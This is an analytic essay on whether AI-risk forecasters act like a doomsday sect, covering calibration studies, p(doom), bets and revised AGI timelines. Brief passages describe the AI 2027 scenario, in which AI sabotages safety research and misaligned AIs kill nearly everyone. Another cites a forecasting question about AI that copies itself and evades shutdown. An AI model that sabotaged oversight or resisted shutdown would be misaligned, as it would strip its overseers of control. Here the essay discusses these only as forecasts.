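CFAR has tried to measure the effects of its workshops. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared surveys that participants filled in shortly before a workshop and about a year later. Of the 196 people who answered the first, 135 answered the second. They rated themselves as happier, more motivated at work and much better at planning their projects. Their incomes and working hours did not change.

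Keys acknowledges that the study had no control group and relied mostly on self-ratings, where participants could easily tell which answer was the good one. Someone who learned at a workshop to plan for obstacles may report doing so more often without actually doing it more. Keys compared early respondents with late ones and concluded that dropout had probably inflated the results only slightly, but this comparison doesn't rule out that the people who stayed all overrated themselves.

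The study found no evidence either way on whether the workshop improved calibration. To stop people from remembering the questions, Keys gave each one to half of the group before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This left samples too small to detect any miscalibration, let alone an improvement. Correct answers to a reasoning puzzle rose from 34% to 43%, which could be chance. CFAR had run a small randomised trial, which is a better design, in 2012, but didn't write it up at the time because it thought the sample was too small to be informative. It later called that decision a mistake. In the same trial, CFAR tried to rate people's reasoning from interviews, but gave up because the ratings were unreliable. It later spent about five years in what it calls hibernation before announcing two pilot workshops, so there have been few recent graduates to study.

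This is a poor showing for an organisation that teaches people to test their beliefs, though it did publish the null results along with the favourable ones.

The best evidence that people can learn the skill comes from outside the community. Between 2011 and 2015, American intelligence agencies ran a forecasting tournament on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of the year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment within the tournament that randomly assigned volunteers to either a training module of about 45 minutes or no training. The module taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. The two groups together had 1,593 people at the start of the first year.

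Training in probability made forecasters more accurate. The researchers used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so their figures need halving to match the ones above. In the first year, people working alone without training scored about 0.22 in the first week of a question, and those with training scored 0.20. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) covers four years of the tournament and reports that training improved accuracy by between 6% and 12%, depending on the year. Working in a team also helped, mostly because members shared information, so discussion doesn't have to lead to groupthink, at least when forecasts are scored.

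That is impressive for an hour's work, but it also makes calibration less distinctive as a mark of the rationalist. According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, the confidence of the thousands of people who forecast in that tournament roughly matched their accuracy over three years. Most of them were presumably not rationalists, just people interested in world affairs.

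### From many questions to one

Good calibration about elections and lockdowns would make rationalists trustworthy about the end of the world only to the extent that the skill carries over to an event that has never happened and can happen only once.

Some of the skill of calibration probably carries over to predictions about AI. A person who has learned from experience that their 99% claims fail one time in five will hesitate before saying 99% about anything. Most prophets don't offer a track record, but when someone does, observers can discount what they say about extinction if the record is bad.

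But people learn calibration from feedback, and the questions in the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average. Anyone forecasting extinction by 2100 has more than seventy years to wait. The methods taught in the training are also hard to apply to advanced AI. In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which principles they had used, and the one most clearly associated with better scores was finding a comparison class, a set of similar past events. The comparison class is obvious for the fall of an Italian prime minister. For the first machines more capable than people, it might be new technologies, failed prophecies, or large animals after humans reached their continent. These give very different answers, and being good at forecasting Italian politics doesn't help someone choose among them.

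In Alexander's bad year, one wrong assumption about lockdowns spoiled many of his predictions at once. Beliefs about AI also depend on shared assumptions, so a person who is wrong about how AI systems work may be wrong about everything that follows, and a hundred correct predictions on other subjects would not have revealed the mistake.

Then there is the arithmetic of small probabilities. Imagine 20 independent questions, each about some disaster to which a forecaster has given a 10% chance, and suppose that none of the disasters happens. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of this is

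0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

and if the true rate is 1%, it is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

Twenty questions without a disaster favour the lower figure by nearly seven to one, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Telling 1% from 0.1% takes far more questions. About 330 would have to pass without a disaster to favour 0.1% by twenty to one.

Extinction gives forecasters only one outcome to be scored on. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives, survival was 0.999 / 0.8, or 1.25, times as likely under the sceptic's forecast. An observer who started at even odds between the two would then be only 56% confident that the sceptic's forecast was better. If humanity doesn't survive, the worried person's forecast looks much better, but nobody is left to score it. This doesn't support the sceptic's position either, since nobody could ever mark down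 a 0.1% forecast for being far too low.

The 2014 survey provides a little direct evidence on whether good calibration goes with particular beliefs. More overconfident people gave cryonics slightly better odds of working (a correlation of 0.116 among 1,112 people), but overconfidence had no significant relationship with any other probability in the survey.

A good calibration record suggests that a forecaster is careful, honest about error and willing to be checked. A self-deceiving person would find it hard to keep up a good score for years on questions that somebody else wrote. But the record supports the forecaster's doctrine only indirectly, through the hope that someone careful about small things is also careful about large ones. A religious meteorologist may be very well calibrated about rain, and nobody would count this as evidence for the resurrection. The same limit applies to rationalists,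 although dated forecasts about AI itself come closer to testing their doctrine.

### What a p(doom) is worth

People in AI safety often ask one another for their "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. A p(doom) of 20% looks just like a scored forecast, but it is based only on arguments and a feeling about how good they are. When a weather service gives a 20% chance of rain, the figure is based on thousands of earlier days, and anyone can check how often it rained when the service said 20%.

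So the number does get some of its authority from elsewhere, and it gets more when the speaker is known for good calibration on other subjects. This needn't be dishonest. People in the community use a probability to state how strongly they believe something, and they know that nobody has scored these. A newspaper reader may well not know that, and will take an expert's "20% chance" as something closer to a measurement.

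A p(doom) is also vague unless the speaker says what counts as doom and by when. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration ended with a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, but gave 30% to at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years. Either figure could be called a p(doom), although the second is 250 times the first.

People who are used to giving probabilities can still give incoherent ones. The organiser of LessWrong's 2024 survey split respondents by whether they were born on an odd or even date. One half estimated separately the chances of certain tariffs and of certain government spending cuts under Donald Trump, and the other half estimated the chance of both together. The average estimate was 23.1% for the cuts alone and 25.9% for the cuts and tariffs together. This looks like the mistake Tversky and Kahneman's students made about Linda,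 when they rated two things together as more likely than one of them alone. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the joint figure should have been clearly lower unless the cuts made the tariffs almost certain. A p(doom) usually depends on several estimates like these, and nobody scores them.

People who don't give a number usually use a phrase such as "a serious risk", which is worse because two people can agree on it without noticing that one means 1% and the other 60%. With numbers, the Future Fund could say how far a critic would have to shift its estimates, and sceptics and worriers could find out which answers would change their minds.

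Numerical estimates can also show whether a community is reciting a creed. Of the 236 people who answered a question in the 2024 survey about the probability of a global catastrophe, a quarter gave 10% or less and a quarter gave more than 65%. That much disagreement suggests they had no shared doctrine on the question, although it was not specifically about AI and a wide spread doesn't mean that anyone's estimate is right.

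## Betting on beliefs, including the end of the world

Someone who announces a p(doom) of 20% loses nothing if that number turns out to be badly wrong. Many rationalists therefore think that people who state a probability should be willing to bet on it. A prophet whose date has passed can usually reinterpret the prophecy as having come true, but that is harder when someone who bet against it expects to be paid.

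### From idea futures to a tax on bullshit

The norm owes most to Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's fellow writer at Overcoming Bias. *Idea Futures* (Hanson 1996) dates his version of the idea to the autumn of 1988 and notes that others had published similar ones. He thought that universities reward researchers for being popular rather than right. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) proposed that scientists stake their reputations more formally, in a market on disputed questions. Newspapers could report the going odds as the current consensus, and funders could pay for work on a question without choosing who did it. *Gambling on Science* (2005) quotes a passage saying that academics would have to "put up or shut up" by backing their claims with at least token bets.

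Hanson also published the proposal in Extropy, a transhumanist magazine whose listed topics included "speculative eschatology". The article, *Idea Futures*, opened by asking readers if they were curious about questions such as whether cryonics is feasible. So the betting norm reached transhumanists early, through a magazine that critics could easily have called religious.

Economists in Stockholm later set up a market for betting on which psychology papers would fail to replicate, according to *Gambling can save science* (2015). Replications suit betting because another team repeats the experiment and everyone soon learns whether the result holds up.

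The economist Alex Tabarrok supplied the slogan in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012), which suggested that the election forecaster Nate Silver publicly commit to betting on the result, with the proceeds going to charity. A bet acts as a tax because people who bet on nonsense lose money on average. In *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok added that the tax also reduces the supply of bullshit, because people who expect to bet think more carefully.

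Tyler Cowen, who blogs with Tabarrok, feared that a betting norm would be "a tax upon ideas". Bryan Caplan, another economist and a keen bettor, replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down in the face of good criticism. Cowen's worry is reasonable when the stakes are high, since $500 means much less to a professor than to a student. Token bets avoid that problem, but the penalty for losing one is mostly embarrassment.

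A bet adds a cost, a deadline and an opponent with a reason to object to vague wording. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum named Remmelt staked $5,000 against an opponent's $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They had to agree on what a crash was, and chose revenue thresholds for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, at least two of which had to be met. Remmelt thought the chance was about 25%, and the opponent thought it was about 4%. By their own estimates, both expected to gain:

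Remmelt: 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500

Opponent: 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800

Any odds implying a probability between 4% and 25% would have suited both of them. They chose odds that imply 16.7%, so from the bet alone an observer can infer only that one of them put the probability above that figure and the other put it below.

### Bets on how fast AI would improve

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to progress more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. In late 2021 they looked for something to disagree about precisely, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. They staked no money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered "epistemic credit" instead, which follows from the logarithmic score:

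credit to Yudkowsky if an AI wins gold = log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

credit to Christiano if none does = log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

One bit would lead an observer who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally to trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's. A commenter thought that was far too large a reward for a question neither man had studied for long, and Christiano largely agreed.

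In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano explained on the page for a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that the two men's wording had left some doubt about whether the AI had to exist before the contest or only by the end of the year. The market resolved to yes, with his confirmation.

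Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. This was the best feature of the bet, because readers knew beforehand how the result should change his view. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about progress, since the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. By then, one LessWrong reader had lost track of which theories had led the two men to disagree.

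In June 2022, image models could not reliably put the right objects in the right relation to each other, and a commenter called Scott Alexander naive for expecting a quick improvement. Alexander bet the commenter that by June 2025 a model would be able to draw at least three of five scenes, with ten tries at each. According to Surge AI, a data-labelling company, the scenes included a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms and a llama with a bell on its tail. Surge AI gives the stake as $3,000, while Alexander gives it as $100.

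Three months later Alexander announced his victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected that the pictures weren't good enough, and he withdrew the claim after Surge's staff judged against him. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) records that forecasters then gave a 90% chance of a model satisfying Edwin Chen of Surge during 2023, and that none did. Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that the newest models still struggled with the fox's lipstick and the llama's bell.

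Alexander finally won the bet in 2025 and described the win in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, granted that Alexander had strong grounds for claiming the bet but denied that AI had mastered composing a whole from its parts. The bet's precise terms settled who won but not the original argument. Alexander's earlier, premature claim of victory is more informative about him. He read ambiguous pictures in his own favour, as believers do with ambiguous prophecies, and he backed down because other people could see the pictures and had the terms in writing.

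Caplan was the sceptic in the third bet. After ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics exam, he bet Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six latest midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan argued in *AI Bet!* that new technologies fall short of what was promised at least 95% of the time, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "mass hysteria". Barnett says in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won 24 bets in a row.

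Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him, but he would not concede because he still saw a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. He then tried a new exam, in case the old one had been in the training data, and GPT-4 got the highest score in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan compared himself to doubting Thomas, who believed in the resurrection only after touching the wounds. Barnett still needs the remaining exams or a concession to formally win, but Caplan changed his mind about the technology within months of making the bet.

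All three bets went well for the person who expected more from AI, though not every bet has. Yudkowsky lost several thousand dollars in 2016 by betting against AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Barnett and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu had also bet on slow progress. Well before the deadline, Barnett wrote on the market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that he expected to lose because his timelines had been too long and he had not thought carefully about the milestones.

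Public concessions like these are fairly good evidence against self-deception, since a group protecting a doctrine would find them painful. But the bets were about what AI can do, so a person could have won every one and still be wrong that AI will kill everyone. An AI that solves olympiad problems may also follow instructions.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet closer to their real disagreement. They wanted a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found no clean one that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky said he had offered several, including that the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, so any payment to him would come just before the end.

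### Paying before the end

An ordinary bet on extinction is useless to the person who fears it, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. The sceptic can solve this by paying first. In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the full terms, given in Caplan (2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth.

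The bet looks like even odds, but Yudkowsky has the use of the money for thirteen years. Let *q* be his probability of doom, and let *r* be the annual return, after inflation, that would make it worth his while to put off spending money. If he spends the $100 now, he breaks even when

100 = (1 − *q*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)¹³

which gives

*q* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2

If *r* is zero, he needs to think doom is at least 50% likely for the bet to be worth taking. If *r* is 5%, he needs to think it only 6% likely, and if *r* is near 5.5%, the bet is worth taking even if he thinks doom is impossible. The table compares this bet with two later ones with the same structure. All the repayments rise with inflation.

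| Bet | Paid in advance | Owed if humanity survives | Break-even chance of doom at 0% | At 3% | At 5% | Rate at which it falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 50% | 27% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 after the end of 2027 | 50% | 44% | 40% | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | 50% | about 44% | about 40% | about 20% |

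Caplan saw this himself and called the 2017 bet primarily a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage after the apocalypse either.

Sumner's question raises a deeper problem, because the bet may reflect a taste for borrowing as much as a fear of AI. However likely Yudkowsky thinks doom is, he should borrow from whichever lender charges less, since he would repay neither if the world ended. That lender is a bank if it will offer him a real rate below 5.5%, and Caplan if the bank charges more. Yudkowsky's beliefs about doom affect only whether he should borrow at all.

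Yudkowsky explained the bet with a joke under Caplan's post. He said he had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning, so he hoped to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" by getting him to bet on the survival of the world. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the odds. Journalists and critics who cite it as his prediction for 2030 should mention the joke.

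The 2024 bet was more serious. Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, thought that human-level AI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Vasco Grilo, an effective altruist who had come to prefer animal charities, put the annual risk of human extinction at one in ten million. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Grilo describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI in return for Colbourn's promise to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn gave himself roughly a 50% chance of never having to pay.

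With that belief, Colbourn would only break even at a real rate of zero. At 3% or 5%, he needed less confidence than he had, so the bet was better for him than doing nothing. One reader told him it would be better still to borrow the €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay perhaps €15,000 in four years. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, though he could get loans backed by cryptocurrency at about 10%. His main reason for betting was to show that he was serious. Another reader complained that betting on poor terms for publicity makes it harder to learn from bets what people really believe.

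Grilo needed assurance that he would be repaid. Colbourn had considered pledging his house, but had heard that a court might not enforce the contract. A full guarantee would also have defeated the purpose of the bet, because if Colbourn had locked away €20,000 to secure a payment of €10,000, he would have had €10,000 less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. As a reader pointed out, he could have given PauseAI €10,000 of his own instead. A doomsday bet is attractive to the believer only if the sceptic trusts them to repay without such security, and a believer who expects to be dead soon has less reason than most people to protect their reputation for repaying debts. Colbourn replied that he valued his reputation more than the stake. Grilo calculated that he needed about a 60% chance of full repayment to do better than investing the money, and thought that Colbourn would probably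 pay.

Yudkowsky was the only person to take Caplan's terms until 2026, when Colbourn accepted them for $250. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) calls this a much better deal than the first, because he expects to double his money in under four years instead of thirteen. The new bet is also more informative to observers, since few people would borrow at a real rate near 20% a year unless they expected not to repay or wanted to make a point.

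None of the three bets has come due. Each can only embarrass the believer, because it will be settled only if the believer is wrong. The bets show that Colbourn means what he says, but they are poor evidence about whether the movement resembles a doomsday sect, because Harold Camping's followers meant what they said too. A follower who sincerely expected Judgment Day on 21 May 2011 should have been happy to take $100 in April and promise to pay back $200 in June.

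### Why believers don't borrow more

Caplan ends his 2026 post by saying he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, as he thinks they obviously would if they took their pessimism seriously. The jibe works against someone who expects to die within a few years and still pays into a pension, but much less well against most people who worry about AI.

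The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether a person who accepts that figure should bother with a pension, and pointed out that humans would still have an almost 90% chance of existing. Spread over the time left until January 2030, a 10% chance of doom is about 3% a year. A saver can treat that as a return three percentage points lower, which is a reason to save somewhat less. It doesn't justify borrowing at 10%, because the yearly interest is higher than the yearly chance of not having to repay. Colbourn's beliefs do justify such a loan, and he had one. He also wanted the money for something other than his own enjoyment, as do many people who worry about AI and would rather spend on preventing the catastrophe.

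Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow applied the same reasoning to whole economies in the paper that won a top prize in Open Philanthropy's contest. A standard equation in economics, the Ramsey rule, relates the real interest rate to people's reasons for preferring money now. With a term for the risk of death, it is roughly

real rate = impatience + annual chance of doom + *γ* × growth in consumption

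where *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With invented but ordinary values of 1% for impatience, 2% for growth and 1 for *γ*, the rate is 3%. An annual chance of doom of 3% would raise it to 6%. Growth of 15% a year would raise it to 16%. Long-term rates had not risen like this when the three economists wrote.

Cowen's remark that portfolios are people's "real bets" is awkward for believers, because if they know something the market doesn't, it is unclear why they don't trade on it. In *Could gambling save science?*, Hanson (1995) had put the same challenge to critics of markets in general, telling anyone who thought prices were obviously wrong to go and take the "free money".

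Someone who believes the world will end can profit from betting on it, but only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money. The usual reply, that nobody can collect after the end of the world, is therefore only partly right. A bond that pays $100 in thirty years, after inflation, is worth about $55 today at a real interest rate of 2% and $41 at 3%. If investors' worry raised the rate from 2% to 3%, someone who had bet against the bond would make about a quarter of its original price.

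Believers have better replies. The trade could lose money for years before other people agree, and someone who borrowed to make it may have to abandon it before then. Someone who expects a boom before the catastrophe should buy shares in AI companies rather than bet against the stock market, so owning a lot of technology stocks is consistent with expecting the catastrophe. Interest rates also move for many reasons. If they rose because governments had borrowed too much, a believer would make the same profit without having been right about AI.

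Low interest rates are therefore decent evidence that most investors expected neither sudden wealth nor the end of the world. They are weaker evidence that those investors were right, because few may have considered the question, and those who had may have lacked the money to move the market. Anyone who relies on investors' good judgement also has to accept it when they change their minds.

### Disasters with survivors

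People can bet normally on disasters that leave someone alive to pay. Holden Karnofsky thinks AI will have dramatic effects but is unsure whether they will be good or bad, so he made a bet with Caplan that covers both. Under the terms given in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky expects to break even if he thinks his chance of winning is one in six.

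Quadrupling output in twenty years takes average growth of about 7.2% a year, and Karnofsky believes his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period of human history. He therefore risks being plainly wrong about something unprecedented. However, Caplan judges the result himself, and the stakes are void if either man dies first, so the famine half of the bet covers only disasters that both survive.

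In August 2026, William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 that, by the end of 2033, American output per person, after inflation, will exceed its previous peak by at least 15% within a year. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, who staked much more, took the other side. At these odds, the break-even probability is 20%. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) shows how precise the terms can become when a real opponent has to accept them. Recovery from a recession doesn't count, because growth is measured from the earlier peak. If official statistics include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide output by the number of humans. However, the parties put no money in escrow and rely on one another's honour for payment.

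If MacAskill's side loses its bet in 2034, people who expected AI to transform the economy by then will have to explain why their prediction failed, and those who staked money on it will have lost that money. Yudkowsky's view would survive, because he told Christiano that rapid economic growth before the end of the world was more likely on Christiano's theory than on his own. He could say he had expected an economy without rapid growth all along.

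Bets therefore test claims about what AI will be able to do and how soon it will change the economy. But someone who expects the catastrophe to arrive with little warning can lose every such bet and keep the belief. To put that belief at risk, they would have to name an earlier sign whose absence would count against it. The best question from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, about AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down, would work. Two people could bet on it with a judge and a deadline, and both could expect to be alive to settle the bet.

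## Revising dated forecasts about AI

A person who loses a bet on when AI will transform the world can still believe that it will and choose a later date. Critics expect religious believers to do this. Their expectation draws heavily on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

### The flood that never came

The three psychologists and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin believed that aliens had warned her of a flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers the day before. When neither came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. In the psychologists' account, committed members then believed more firmly than ever and began looking for converts, which they had hardly done before. Under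 Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people who have given up a great deal for a belief find its failure painful, and winning new believers eases the pain.

The archival research Jacobine shared, by the independent scholar Thomas Kelly, contradicts much of this. Kelly read the psychologists' own notes and found that the group had sought converts for months. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing". The members took Riecken for a spiritual authority. On the night itself, he told one of them that he was losing his faith, then returned to the house and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin, who had been in despair, wrote the message about the light only after that. The group soon dissolved, and she told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected saucers to pick anyone up. Kelly also cites later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i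 group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions generally weakened conviction or recruitment.

One reader of Jacobine's post suspected that Kelly was overstating the discrepancy, but had not read the original book. The historian Aaron Gulyas made a better objection in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, pointing out that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Martin gave up the date but spent much of her later life passing on messages from aliens. The critics' expectation therefore survives in a weaker form. A failed date often breaks up a group, but some of its members may keep the wider doctrine.

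A forecaster can move a date without relying on faith. Suppose a forecaster thinks that advanced AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to 50% after about 6.6 years, so that is the forecaster's median date. If a year passes without advanced AI, the median is still 6.6 years away. It has moved a year later even though the forecaster's yearly estimate hasn't changed. Better tests of faith are whether the revisions go in both directions and whether outsiders can check the reasons for them.

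It also matters whether a forecaster revises the date when advanced AI arrives, the way people build it, or the probability that it ends in catastrophe. Critics who call the movement a religion see the predicted catastrophe as its doctrine, so to them a change in the date is only a detail.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to rearrange matter atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to destroy humanity unless superhuman AI came first. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team would build such an AI between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected these and other mistaken forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had just published an essay treating death from AI as virtually certain,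 and Garfinkel thought newcomers were giving Yudkowsky's opinion too much weight.

Yudkowsky's forecast of how advanced AI would develop has also held up badly. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team of programmers using a few deep insights to create "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon take over the world. When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated the importance of computing power and accumulated content. Garfinkel finds Hanson's view closer to what happened, since today's AI depends on huge amounts of computing power and data.

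Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. To go from 50% to 99%, a person needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. His dates passed and the path he described came to look wrong, yet his confidence in the catastrophe rose, which is uncomfortably close to what the critics would predict.

In Yudkowsky's defense, he had already reversed his most important belief, going from wanting to hurry the Singularity to fearing it, and few prophets do that. A person can also reasonably become more worried, even though their old timetable was wrong, if AI improves quickly while nobody finds a reliable way to make it safe. But Garfinkel observes that when Yudkowsky wrote about his youthful mistakes, he mostly explained why he had been slow to see the danger, and did not treat the mistakes as a reason to be less confident.

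Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later admitted that he should have explained how he chose them and done more to show how much weight Yudkowsky's opinion deserves. He stood by the nanotechnology example, which Yudkowsky's defenders had compared to a silly school essay, because most teenagers who write silly essays don't go on to found an organisation to deal with the danger.

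In the main defence, a commenter argued that breaking new ground is unlike forecasting the weather, that "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people without embarrassing misses never made a big claim. The commenter added that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over ten years, and considered this better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and having reliable probabilities are different skills. He was right, and the commenter also conceded that there was a good case for calling Yudkowsky overconfident. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read his arguments, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 99%. The shift in opinion towards him is also weak evidence if, as Garfinkel suspects, some of it comes from people deferring to him.

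### AI 2027 and its moving dates

Daniel Kokotajlo has a better record. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about the next five years of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that someone who didn't check the publication date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Alexander was giving his impression, not scoring the predictions, and he was by then working with Kokotajlo on the sequel. The story also stopped in 2026, before any catastrophe, so even a perfect match would show only that Kokotajlo is good at forecasting what AI can do.

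OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the sequel, AI 2027, in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and surpasses the best humans at every mental task within about a year. A committee of officials and company leaders, alarmed by signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee votes to keep racing, and AIs with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe.

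Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that he and his co-authors wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. He recalled giving the particular goals that its AIs develop perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He also argued that a story made up of the most likely event each month would be too quiet. If every month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary, each month will most likely be uneventful, but the chance of two years without anything extraordinary is only 0.97²⁴, or 48%.

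The title of *AI 2027* misled people. The forecasters saw 2027 as about the most likely single year (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they gave a 50% chance, were later. The table shows how those medians have moved for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). One reason for the changes involves a model's time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the time people typically need for the tasks that the model completes half the time.

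| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2025 | 2028 (had been 2027) | 2031 (had been 2032) | Kokotajlo: good test scores leave gaps to fill before AI can do real work. Lifland: the team's model gave early dates |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: errors in the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo: a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
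| November 2025 to January 2026 | 2030, then December 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario, and results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Time horizons growing faster, and coding agents suddenly far more useful |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue |

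Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo pushed his median forecast back by about two and a half years. Only nine months had passed, so the shift reflected a change of mind and not just the passage of time. A few months later he partly reversed the shift. Several newspapers made the original change look bigger by comparing his old mode with a new median.

The longer history of these forecasts also differs from that of a typical prophet's. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, so his largest revisions brought the date closer, and he made them before any date had failed. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in 2025. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted the short timelines of AI safety people, because he thought the field attracted those who already held such views. He writes that he can't remember exactly why he moved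 to 2035 in mid-2024, but that it was at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". He is honest about this influence, but people also come to share a creed by spending time with those who already hold it.

Other forecasters revised their dates in the same direction at about the same time. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), only one of the people it tracks moved their date earlier during 2025, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did so. They may all have been responding to the same news, since AI improved quickly that winter, but they also read one another. Kokotajlo says he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt for one of his estimates in the August update. Their similar revisions are therefore weaker evidence than independent ones would be.

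### Marking their own homework

The authors have also compared the scenario with events. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A reader can convert that into dates:

actual time = predicted time / pace

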